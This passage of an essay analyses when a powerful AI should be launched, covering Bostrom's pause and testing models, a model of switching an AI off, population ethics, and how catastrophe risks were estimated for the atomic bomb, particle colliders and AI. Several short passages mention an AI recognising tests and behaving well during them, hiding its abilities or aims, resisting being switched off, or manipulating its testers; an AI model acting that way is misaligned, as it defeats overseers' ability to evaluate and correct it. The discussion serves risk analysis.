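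When waiting can make the technology safer, greater benefits do much less to justify an immediate launch. In the now-or-never model, the acceptable risk approaches 100% as life after a success gets better. Bostrom shows that the limit for launching today stays well below that, even if the benefit is infinite. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the limit is about 19% without discounting and 34% with a 3% discount rate. A better life after success makes success more important, and when the risk is high, waiting improves the odds of success enough to outweigh the delay.

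Bostrom also varies how people value their years. These are his best waits when the risk falls by 10% a year.

| How people value their years | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Discounted, life twice as good after success | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, with extra years worth less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

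Discounting alone lengthens the wait, because people then care less about the distant centuries they might miss. If life after a success would be much better than life now, discounting can instead shorten the wait, because people want the better life sooner. Diminishing value makes people more cautious, as it did when the choice was now or never, but it changes the wait by less than two years in these cases.

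With a starting risk of 20%, waiting eight months raises expected life by only about ten months, from 1,120 years to 1,120.8. Launching immediately would be almost as good, so a small change in the assumptions can move the best date far from eight months.

Bostrom assumes that everyone has a constant 2.5% yearly risk of death, because that produces a life expectancy of 40 years. In a population of 8 billion, this would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. His own figure for daily deaths implies 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. Most people die late in life, so a short delay causes far fewer deaths than the formula implies.

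The rest of the formula stays the same, since every survivor still gains 1,400 years from a successful launch. If the risk starts at 20% and the yearly death rate is 0.8%, the best wait rises from eight months to about 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. People alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged, which would shorten the wait somewhat, but it would still last for years. The case for waiting therefore seems considerably stronger than Bostrom's table suggests, even from his own moral standpoint.

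### Pausing late and testing

Safety work is unlikely to progress at a constant speed, so Bostrom divides it into stages around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. He assumes moderate progress before AGI exists, because researchers can study only weaker systems and theories. Once it exists but before anyone deploys it widely, they can examine the real system and use it to speed up their work. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, followed by about a year of fast progress, several years at roughly the pre-AGI pace, and then very slow progress indefinitely.

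In his scenarios the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% in the first of these stages, 25% in the second, 5% or 10% in the third and 2% in the last. The simple formula helps explain why the best pause is usually short. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is above about 2% when it falls at 70% a year, above 8% at 25% a year, and above 54% at 2% a year. A pause that made sense in the first few months may therefore stop making sense after the easy problems are solved, even though the system is still dangerous.

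In Bostrom's full version, which includes discounting and a better life after success, it is often best to pause for some months or a few years. If developers could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, it would sometimes be best to speed up that first stage and then pause, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Speeding up can help because a year of work on the real system achieves more than a year of preparation.

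Companies already have commercial reasons to speed up, but the later pause in this advice requires them to hold back a finished and very valuable product. If they hurry and never pause, they lose years of preparation and gain nothing in return. The advice also assumes the burst of progress will happen. Researchers could plausibly learn more from the real system, but a system with dangerous aims and superhuman abilities might also be harder to study safely than its predecessors.

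The death rate could also change during a pause. Near-AGI systems might help people make biological weapons or set off a major war, which would be a reason to keep the pause short. Better medicine would be a reason to allow a longer one. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that cuts age-related decline by 90% within five years. A 50-year wait would then carry about the same risk of death as a wait of less than ten years today, so people could let safety work continue until very little danger remained.

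In another of his models, developers don't know how dangerous their system is and run tests to find out. The risk at the start is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, with each value equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth. The probability of failing a test equals the system's current risk, so a system with a 40% risk has a 40% chance of failing.

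The average risk is 50% before any work and has fallen to 40% by the first test. The developers should lower their estimate to about 24% if the system passes and raise it to about 64% if it fails. A single early result can therefore change the estimate a lot. The tests are much worse at distinguishing moderate risks, since a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time.

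The best plan in this model is to let the test results determine when to launch, for example by launching after several passes and continuing to work after a failure. The average delay is still fairly short, but dangerous systems are delayed longer and safer ones are launched sooner. The dam planner benefited in the same way from waiting to see what the valley was worth. Bostrom stresses that testing has value only if decision-makers are willing to let the results change what they do.

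His tests are weak, but he optimistically assumes that each result gives independent evidence about the system's danger. Real tests may all miss the same danger, especially if an AI can recognise tests and behave well during them. Developers might then learn hardly more from ten passes than from one.

### Pausing an AI that can be switched off

Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds pauses to Jones's model of how long society should run a powerful AI. Jones's simplest version had no growth outside the years of AI use. Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2% a year, so society gives up less growth by switching the AI off. In the case where this change matters most, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15.

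Houlden then considers a six-month pause before an AI that would raise growth to 30% a year and carry a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The pause reduces that yearly risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. It is worthwhile only if extra wealth loses its value slowly and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. The pause raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27% in the best case, but lowers it by around 0.4% in the worst cases because people have to wait for the growth.

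People who care less about extra wealth also gain less from the pause, because they would avoid most of the danger anyway by stopping the AI early. By Jones's stopping rule, someone with logarithmic utility would run this AI for about 80 years, at a total extinction risk of 55%. Someone with a γ of 2, who cares less about extra wealth, would run it for only five years, at a total risk of about 5%. Making each year safer therefore helps the first person far more.

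Planning to stop early works only if stopping is possible. Jones and Houlden both assume that society can switch the AI off at any time and that the danger then ends. If a superintelligence resisted being switched off, or if people had copied it widely, even the cautious person would face the whole danger from the start, so a safer launch would matter much more to them.

Houlden also calculated the best length of pause, and at first found that few assumptions justified any pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code, which had sometimes chosen a pause that was better than slightly shorter or longer ones but not the best overall. His corrected results favour a pause in some cases he had missed, so the original finding is not good evidence against pausing.

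### How a pause can go wrong

In all these models, a decision-maker can simply set the launch date. Bostrom lists many ways a real pause, or even a campaign for one, could backfire. Researchers could carry on in secret or move to less careful companies and countries. A government might exempt military projects, and the work would continue with more emphasis on weapons and less public oversight. Countries that signed an agreement might cheat or come into conflict over accusations of cheating.

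A pause could also lead to a sudden leap in capability once it ended, if it stopped the training of new models but not the production of chips or the improvement of algorithms. People would then have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first. Robert Wiblin, summarising an interview about a moratorium on superintelligence, adds that many developers might gather just below the permitted level, ready to race as soon as the limit was lifted.

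This would undermine the main reason for waiting. If safety work reduced the risk by 10% a year but accumulating hardware cancelled half of that progress, no wait would be worthwhile under Bostrom's formula at a starting risk of 20%. But the problem depends on what the pause covers. Wiblin's guest suggests extending the restrictions to the handful of companies that make crucial chipmaking equipment, which would slow the accumulation of hardware. It would also require wider and more intrusive controls, which Bostrom fears could push the world towards totalitarianism.

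If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse a later one that was needed. If campaigners warned of disaster and none occurred, the public might stop listening to them. One reader of Bostrom's paper replied that a pause in 2023 might have been too early, but that one in 2026 was unlikely to be. Bostrom accepts that even failed campaigns can do good, for example by attracting more money for safety research.

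The pause could also become permanent. Bostrom compares a society that repeatedly postpones the launch to a swimmer who resolves to enter cold water but keeps putting it off by another minute. This could happen even if nobody was inconsistent, because the people in charge might always be healthy and fairly young, with good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. By the time they were old, others would have replaced them.

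Wiblin's guest describes much the same process but sees it as an advantage. A long moratorium could come to seem normal, discourage speculative investment and become easier to maintain. The guest also thinks people who discuss AI underestimate how far moral norms can change and too readily assume companies will follow financial incentives. Whether a self-sustaining pause is a success or a failure depends on whether the world would be better off if it ended. Someone who thinks superintelligence could one day be safe and enormously valuable has reason to want a clear way to end the pause, such as a rule that allows deployment once a system meets agreed standards. Bostrom sees the attraction of such a rule but doubts officials could define the standards precisely enough.

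Different kinds of pause carry these dangers to different degrees. The leading developer could use some of its lead for extra safety work, and that pause would end when a competitor caught up. It needs no new authority and is unlikely to become permanent, but it would be short if, as Bostrom thinks, the leading companies are only a few months apart. A national moratorium could last longer, but with a greater risk of bad regulation or military exemptions. An international ban with inspections would leave fewer places for the work to move to, and for that reason it might be the hardest to end. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could instead suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI data centres were idle.

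The standard example gives a rough idea of how much it matters that a pause could become permanent. With Bostrom's death rate and a starting risk of 50%, waiting 9.4 years raises expected life from 700 years to about 910, while a permanent ban would leave everyone with 40. The pause is worth trying if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 24%. With a starting risk of 20%, the eight-month pause gains so little that a one in 1,300 chance of permanence would cancel the benefit. With today's actual death rate and the same 20% risk, the best pause is much longer and gains much more, so it would still be worthwhile with up to roughly an 8% chance of permanence.

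## Counting people who do not yet exist

The best launch dates given so far depend only on the life expectancy of people alive today. This reflects what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. On an impersonal view, the lives of people who may or may not come to exist also count. Extinction would then destroy much more than the 320 billion years of life that the people in the standard example have left, because it would also prevent every later life. Someone who presses the button to live longer ignores almost all of that loss.

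### The last one per cent

According to the online encyclopaedia entry *Derek Parfit*, the British philosopher ended his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he believed the difference between the two wars was much greater.

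With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill another 80 million. If only deaths matter, Parfit is wrong. But the 80 million survivors of the first war could rebuild, and their descendants might live on Earth for hundreds of millions of years. Rendall, who writes about population ethics, cites one estimate that killing everyone would be about a million times worse.

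Most people don't share Parfit's judgement at first. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported on a study that put versions of his comparison to 1,251 members of the British public. In the basic version, which had a catastrophe killing 80% of people instead of 99%, fewer than a quarter thought the final step to extinction was the greater difference. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. The prompts may have hinted at an answer, but many people seem not to have thought about later generations until prompted.

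The same omission affected the Cold War debate over whether it would be better to be "red or dead", to live under communism or die in a nuclear war. McMahan (1986) objected that this choice was too narrow a basis for judging nuclear deterrence because it ignored people in other countries and, perhaps most importantly, the effects of a nuclear war on future generations.

### Safety before speed

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that the size of the future makes safety a higher priority than speed. He held this view even though delay would also be a great loss. If an advanced civilisation could settle other star systems and support enormous numbers of happy lives, every year of delay would waste a vast number of them.

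Suppose the good future could last a billion years. A ten-year delay would lose one hundred-millionth of it, while extinction would lose all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth ten million years of delay. Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should make the future safe first and worry about speed later. He recognised that the answer is different for someone who cares only about people now alive, who benefit only if the technology arrives in their lifetime.

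Bostrom's 2026 paper takes that second standpoint. He had planned to work out the best launch date from the impersonal standpoint too, but left that out because the paper was already long.

### The best launch date for humanity

Binder's 2021 model supplies a simple version of the missing calculation. Humanity faces a constant yearly risk m of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. A superintelligence with the right goals would end that risk for good, and one with the wrong goals would kill everyone. The only aim is to maximise the chance that humanity survives. If developers launch after t years, that chance is

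S(t) = exp(−m × t) × (1 − p(t))

The first factor is the chance that humanity survives until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch succeeds. As before, p(t) is the risk at launch and r is the speed at which safety work reduces it. Waiting slightly longer shrinks the first factor at the rate m and raises the second at the rate r × p/(1 − p). The two balance when

p = m/(m + r)

and the best wait is

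t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m + r)/m]

If the background risk is 0.1% a year and the AI risk falls by 10% a year, m is 0.001 and r is 0.105, so developers should launch when the AI risk has fallen to about 0.9%. That takes about 29 years if the AI risk starts at 20%, and about 38 years if it starts at 50%.

The rule is to keep waiting as long as another year of safety work would reduce the launch risk by more than the chance that something else wipes out humanity that year. When the launch risk is 0.9%, another year of work lowers it by about 0.09 percentage points, which roughly equals the risk from other causes.

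The table compares this plan with the one that gives people alive today the longest lives, using Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year.

| Starting risk | Aim | Wait | Risk at launch | Chance humanity survives | Expected years per living person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Longest lives | 8 months | 19% | 81% | 1,121 |
| 20% | Survival | 29 years | 0.9% | 96% | 692 |
| 50% | Longest lives | 9.4 years | 19% | 81% | 910 |
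| 50% | Survival | 38 years | 0.9% | 95% | 565 |

The two plans differ so much because, in this example, a person's risk of dying during a year of waiting is 25 times humanity's risk of extinction. If the launch risk started at 20%, more than half of the people alive today would die before the launch under the survival plan. Each person alive today would lose about 430 expected years of life, while humanity's chance of survival would rise by 15 percentage points.

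The background risk of 0.1% a year is only an assumption. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the existential risk over the next century at about 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war. Together these come to about 0.03% a year. At that rate, developers should wait about 40 years for the launch risk to fall from 20% to 0.3%. If the background risk were 1% a year, they should launch after about eight years, at a risk of 8.7%.

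Impersonal concern does not always make people more cautious. Binder points out that a constant background risk guarantees extinction eventually, so any chance of a successful launch is better than never launching. At a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average. If success brought an average of a million years, the acceptable risk in a now-or-never choice would be 99.9%, higher even than Bostrom's 97%. The caution in the table comes entirely from the chance to wait. Anyone who thinks better diplomacy or biosecurity could remove most of the background risk should also doubt that giving up superintelligence would doom humanity.

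Binder warns that publishing a safety technique could encourage selfish actors to deploy a system that is still much too dangerous for humanity, because they accept a higher launch risk. In his model, though, safety improves steadily, so such an actor would eventually launch at that level of risk anyway. Publishing the technique makes matters worse only if the earlier launch takes away time in which someone could have stopped it or made it safer.

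### Whether anyone loses by not being born

The impersonal calculation assumes that preventing future lives is a loss. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, discusses a third child she could have had but did not. On a person-affecting view, her decision did not harm that child, because the child never existed. The same reasoning seems to apply to all the generations that extinction would prevent. On this view, the deaths of everyone alive would still be terrible, but the absence of later generations would harm nobody.

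This is an attractive account of why people have no duty to have as many happy children as possible, but it does not follow that people who don't exist yet never matter. In *The Further Future* (1983), Parfit imagines a man who leaves a trap on his land that maims a five-year-old ten years later. The man is to blame even though the child had not been born when he left the trap.

Parfit's harder example is a choice between two energy policies. The risky one gives people a somewhat higher standard of living for two centuries and then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. Over that time, the policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the victims would never have existed under the safe policy. If their lives are worth living, the risky policy does not make them worse off, so it is hard to explain on a strict person-affecting view why choosing it was wrong.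 Most people think it was wrong, which is a good reason to doubt the strict view. The example doesn't prove that failing to create happy people is bad, because the policy's victims exist and suffer, while extinction leaves no later victims.

Other reasons to prevent extinction have nothing to do with creating as many lives as possible. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* describes philosophers who think people should conserve valuable things that already exist, including humanity. Someone might want to preserve an old forest without wanting to plant trees everywhere. This reason can support serious caution, but it doesn't make extinction a million times worse than a war that kills almost everyone.

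Even a person-affecting planner would have to count some people born after today. Children born during a ten-year wait would be alive at the launch, with long lives to lose. A planner who reconsidered the date every year would include them, and so might wait longer than one who fixed the date today.

### A future that is short, bad or far away

Discounting is one way to give later generations less weight. Shulman and Thornley note that American agencies discount future benefits by 2% to 7% a year when comparing them with present costs. At 3% a year, one life today counts as much as 2.6 million lives 500 years from now, and an endless future counts only as much as about 33 years at today's value.

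Discounting can make the best launch date much earlier. Suppose a planner counts everyone who will ever live but discounts at 3%, and expects a successful launch to make life twice as good. With the same background risk and safety progress as before, the risk at which it is best to launch rises from 0.9% to about 12%. If the risk starts at 20%, the wait falls from 29 years to about five. As in Bostrom's models, a planner who discounts the future prefers to get the better life sooner.

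The case for discounting depends on the reason for it. Agencies discount partly because money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere, and partly because people are impatient. Impatience about one's own old age is a poor reason to care less about a stranger born later. The chance that humanity won't survive to enjoy the benefits is a better reason, but the 0.1% background risk already accounts for that.

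Another objection, raised by the philosopher David Thorstad in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), is that the future may be short. If every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction, eliminating this century's risk gains one extra century on average, because the danger returns in the next. The gain is the same whether the risk per century is 1% or 20%. *Summary: High risk, low reward* explains that, on current estimates of the risk, the gain rises only modestly if the future improves over time. Preventing extinction becomes overwhelmingly valuable if humanity is in a brief "time of perils", after which most of the danger disappears and life keeps improving.

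Binder's model includes a long, safe period because a successful superintelligence ends the background risk for good. If it only halved that risk, it would be best to launch when the launch risk had fallen to about 0.5%, and the wait from a starting risk of 20% would rise to about 36 years. Doubts about a long, safe future therefore give later generations less weight relative to people alive today, but they don't give someone who cares only about humanity's survival a reason to launch sooner.

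The future could also be bad. Roberts describes the antinatalist position that humanity ought to choose extinction, even if future people would have been happy and harmed nobody. Few people accept this, but those who reject it can still worry that future suffering will outweigh future happiness. Mogensen notes that Parfit returned to this question late in life. Anyone who expects the future to be bad on balance has no impersonal reason to protect it, although the 8 billion people alive today would still have good reason to object to the button.

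### Tiny probabilities and ordinary budgets

Huge numbers of possible lives can make almost any sacrifice look worthwhile. If 8 billion people lived in each century for a billion years, there would be 80 million billion lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would then save 80,000 lives on average, so comparing expected lives saved with lives lost could justify a policy that was certain to kill 79,000 people. Nobody can tell whether a policy reduces the risk by one in a trillion or not at all, and many people distrust any rule that lets such guesses outweigh certain deaths.

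Shulman and Thornley make a political version of this objection. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in risk. They might pay researchers to abandon slightly risky work, or train people in sealed underground colonies to rebuild civilisation, and fund these programmes by cutting pensions and medical care. Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on the premise because voters would not accept such sacrifices.

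Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need to count future people to justify doing much more to prevent catastrophes. By Ord's figures, each American has roughly a 1% risk of dying over the next decade in a nuclear war, pandemic or AI disaster that kills at least 5 billion people. Shulman and Thornley propose measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade, including better disease detection, biosecurity and AI safety research. They estimate that these would reduce the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

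In a world of at most 9 billion people, this would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. Saving them is worth $1.27 trillion at the US Department of Transportation's lowest value for preventing a death, about $7 million. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces the benefit to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. If the reduction in risk is larger, at 0.5 percentage points, then the benefits are more than 20 times the costs, using the department's main value of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate.

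The estimated reduction in risk is the weak point because it is a judgement. The measures would break even if they reduced the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or 0.08 if only Americans alive today count. But the estimate leaves out benefits to other countries and the prevention of smaller disasters, so the conclusion doesn't depend on counting the benefits generously.

Shulman and Thornley also claim that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on the overwhelming importance of future generations, because both would fund the most effective measures first and later measures would achieve less. This is plausible for spending, but much less plausible for delaying a technology that might greatly extend people's lives. In the timing model, people who care only about the living would launch at a 19% risk, while those who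 care only about humanity's survival would wait until the risk was below 1%. Shulman and Thornley list missing out on life-extending technologies among the burdens of very cautious regulation.

Distrust of tiny probabilities doesn't remove this conflict, because a fall in risk from 19% to 1% is not tiny. The conflict also doesn't depend on the future being astronomically large. Compared with the eight-month wait, the 29-year wait takes about 3.4 trillion expected years from people alive today and raises humanity's chance of survival by 15 percentage points. If future people count equally, the longer wait is better as long as success would lead to more than about 23 trillion years of future people's lives, which a population of 8 billion would live in about 2,900 years.

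### What someone who wants to press can reply

A woman who would press the button for a longer life could say that never being born harms nobody. This reply is principled if she applies it consistently, but she would then have to explain what was wrong with Parfit's risky energy policy or accept that nothing was. She would also have to count the interests of everyone alive, including people who want humanity to continue. Shulman and Thornley argue that cost-benefit analysis should include what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments, so concern for later generations can count even if only the interests of living people do.

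She could instead accept that future people matter but give them less weight. With each of their years counting for a tenth as much as a living person's, the longer wait would still be better if humanity lasted about 29,000 years after a successful launch. At a hundredth, humanity would have to last about 290,000 years, roughly as long as our species has existed. To justify the early launch, she would need to give future people almost no weight, discount them steeply, or expect their future to be short or bad. She would have to defend any of these positions separately, because none follows from her willingness to risk her own life.

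She might say that she is also pressing for a launch for the sake of later generations, because a successful superintelligence would protect them from other dangers. In Binder's model, this is a good reason to launch once the risk has fallen to about 1%. At a risk of 19%, those generations would have a better chance of existing if she waited.

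## Judging the probability of catastrophe when it cannot be measured

A planner who intends to launch once the risk has fallen to 1% needs a way to tell when it has. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, but humans have never gone extinct, so the risk of extinction has to be estimated from theory, indirect evidence or judgement. Physicists have had to make such estimates at least twice, for the first atomic bombs and for particle colliders.

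### The bomb and the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the atomic bomb, warned that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which could heat the surrounding air until it fused too, and the reaction might spread around the world.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote the 1946 report on this danger. The reaction can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy as radiation, so they compared the two rates. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately assumed a rate that seemed too high. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, though the three men admitted a "distant probability" that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself.

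The missing measurements came in the early 1950s from an accelerator that Oak Ridge National Laboratory built for the purpose. They showed that fusion was even less likely than the report had assumed (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). The physicists had been right, but at the first test they had only a theoretical estimate of the most important number.

The report gives no probability of disaster. The best-known figure comes from Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that he had decided to stop the work if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance had been slightly lower. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million comes to about 7,000 expected deaths.

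Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists, thought ignition was impossible and rejected the figure. He suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", according to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003). In Nautilus, the science journalist Philip Ball also doubts how much of Buck's interview took place, because many of the quotations repeat a book Compton had published in 1956. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thinks Compton probably did give the figure, since Compton apparently never corrected such a damaging story. If so, the figure is evidence of the risk Compton was willing to take rather than of the actual risk.

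### The collider reviews

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Before it opened, some people feared it might create a strangelet, a tiny, hypothetical lump of matter that could turn every nucleus it touched into more of the same until it had converted the whole Earth.

In 1999, the physicist Wit Busza and three colleagues examined the danger in a report for Brookhaven, and the physicist Arnon Dar and two colleagues did the same in a paper at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Busza's group considered a disaster "firmly excluded" by theory. Both groups also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, yet the Moon still exists and stars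 do not collapse into strange matter at any noticeable rate. From this, Dar's group calculated that the risk from ten years of experiments was at most one in 50 million. In its revised report, Busza's group gave limits from one in 50 billion to one in 100,000, depending on how cautious its assumptions were.

Kent mainly criticized the physicists for treating these limits as reassuring. With 6 billion people alive, a risk of one in 50 million comes to 120 expected deaths, and a risk of one in 100,000 comes to 60,000. He thought it clear that no government would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. By the usual principles of risk analysis, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing the expected number of people for certain.

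An upper limit on a risk is not an estimate of it, and Kent stresses that the true risk may well have been zero. But the limit by itself can reassure people only if they would still go ahead knowing that the true risk was that high.

The physicists also misread their own numbers. Dar's group claimed that its limit made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but a limit of one in 50 million per decade allows a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that time. In the first version of its report, Busza's group wrote that a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

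Kent later guessed how this second mistake arose. On the group's cautious assumptions, if a disaster at the collider were almost certain, about 10,000 dangerous strangelets should have formed on the Moon during its lifetime, and the Moon would have had almost no chance of surviving. If the collider's risk were one in 10,000, only one should have formed on average, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster but is weak evidence against a risk of one in 10,000.

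After Kent's criticism, Busza's group withdrew its reassurances and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Kent understood that the American government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the original report, and he knew of no attempt to get approval again. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the press had lost interest by the time the errors became known. The collider ran for many years without a disaster, but that does not show the original reasoning was sound, because people who take a one in 10,000 risk nearly always survive it.

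Kent considers the objection that he ignored the benefits of the research. He agrees that benefits can justify a risk but denies that they can make it negligible. Similarly, an AI developer might argue that curing diseases is worth a 1% risk of extinction, but those benefits would not make the risk small.

### When the calculation itself is wrong

The collider reviews illustrate a wider problem. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, a calculated risk is only the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind the calculation is sound. To find the actual probability, we also have to allow for a mistake in the argument:

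P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X means that the catastrophe happens, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and we think that even then the chance of catastrophe would be only one in 1,000. The total is

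0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The total risk in this example is about one in a million, a thousand times the risk in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so reporting an even lower risk would change the total very little. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a CERN physicist once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the laboratory's newer Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would cause a disaster. With that figure in the example, the total risk would still be about one in a million.

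Serious mistakes in scientific papers are common enough to matter when judging very small risks. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The strangelet argument by Dar's group has about 30 steps. If each step had a 0.01% chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the risk the group was trying to rule out.

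A mistake can lie in the theory, in the model that applies it or in the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was only 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity produces heat. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15 because their model left out an important lithium reaction. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

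In 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom described a subtler flaw in the collider reviews. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, even if such disasters are common, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year, though their correction depends on a complicated model of when planets form.

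Independent arguments can reduce the chance that a mistake goes unnoticed. The LHC's main safety study argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that did not would probably keep an electric charge and so be detectable in cosmic-ray collisions, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. The chance may be higher if the arguments share a theory, because an error in that theory could undermine both.

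Ord and colleagues still thought this study insufficient. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC, and the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed would have to be below about 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought nobody had shown the risk was that low, though they did not claim it was higher.

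The formula is more useful for judging an AI company's claim that its model is extremely safe than for judging a forecaster's view that the model is dangerous. Suppose a company calculates a risk of one in a million, but there is a 10% chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 5%. The total risk is then about 0.5%, above the 0.28% limit that Growiec and Prettner calculated for their planner.

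The chance that an argument is flawed can also be a reason to lower a high estimate. For example, an argument may imply a 50% risk but have a 40% chance of being unsound. If the risk would be 5% in that case, the overall estimate is 32%. Arguments that catastrophe is likely deserve the same scrutiny as arguments for safety when they have many uncertain steps.

### What experts estimate for AI

Nobody has a theory of AI that would support a calculation like the ones physicists made. The published probabilities of catastrophe are mostly judgements, and they differ widely.

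In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about outcomes as bad as human extinction, wording the question in four ways. The median answer was 5% for three of the wordings and 10% for the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. Even among the 68% who thought good outcomes from highly capable AI were more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

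People who work on preventing catastrophes tend to give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential security gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Amodei put the risk at 10% to 25% in a 2023 interview. Aaronson forecast about 2% the same year.

Each group may be unrepresentative. People who think the danger is imaginary are unlikely to attend a summit about it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts survey and declined to take part because he thought many of its questions assumed the viewpoint of people who fear extinction. AI Impacts replies that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. That is good evidence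 that few people gave up halfway, but it doesn't account for people like Dietterich, who never started.

Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts, collected in May and June 2026, of the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62%, and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of prediction, put it at 70%. If such events are much more or less common than forecasters expect, people will have some evidence about whose judgement to trust. That evidence would be limited, since someone could predict accidents well and still be wrong about extinction.

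These figures differ from the p in the button case because a forecast for the century includes the chance that people will delay or abandon a dangerous system, while p is the risk if someone deploys it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that developers will hold back until their system is safe, and a 20% risk of extinction if they don't. Her forecast is 10%, but she should use 20% when deciding whether to press the button. A developer who cites the 10% in favour of launching understates the risk, because that figure includes the chance that developers will wait.

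### What safety tests can add

Developers can learn something about the probability of catastrophe by testing a system before they release it, for example by checking whether it can break into computers or help someone make a weapon. Such tests can reveal a danger nobody had suspected, but a pass is useful only if a dangerous system would probably have failed.

Häggström sees three problems with the tests that AI companies use. The tests can cover only a small part of what users will ask a system to do, and users kept finding new abilities in advanced models for months after release. A system might also recognise a test and hide its abilities or aims. Finally, testers have to use a system before they know whether it is safe, so a system that is very good at manipulating people could manipulate the testers first.

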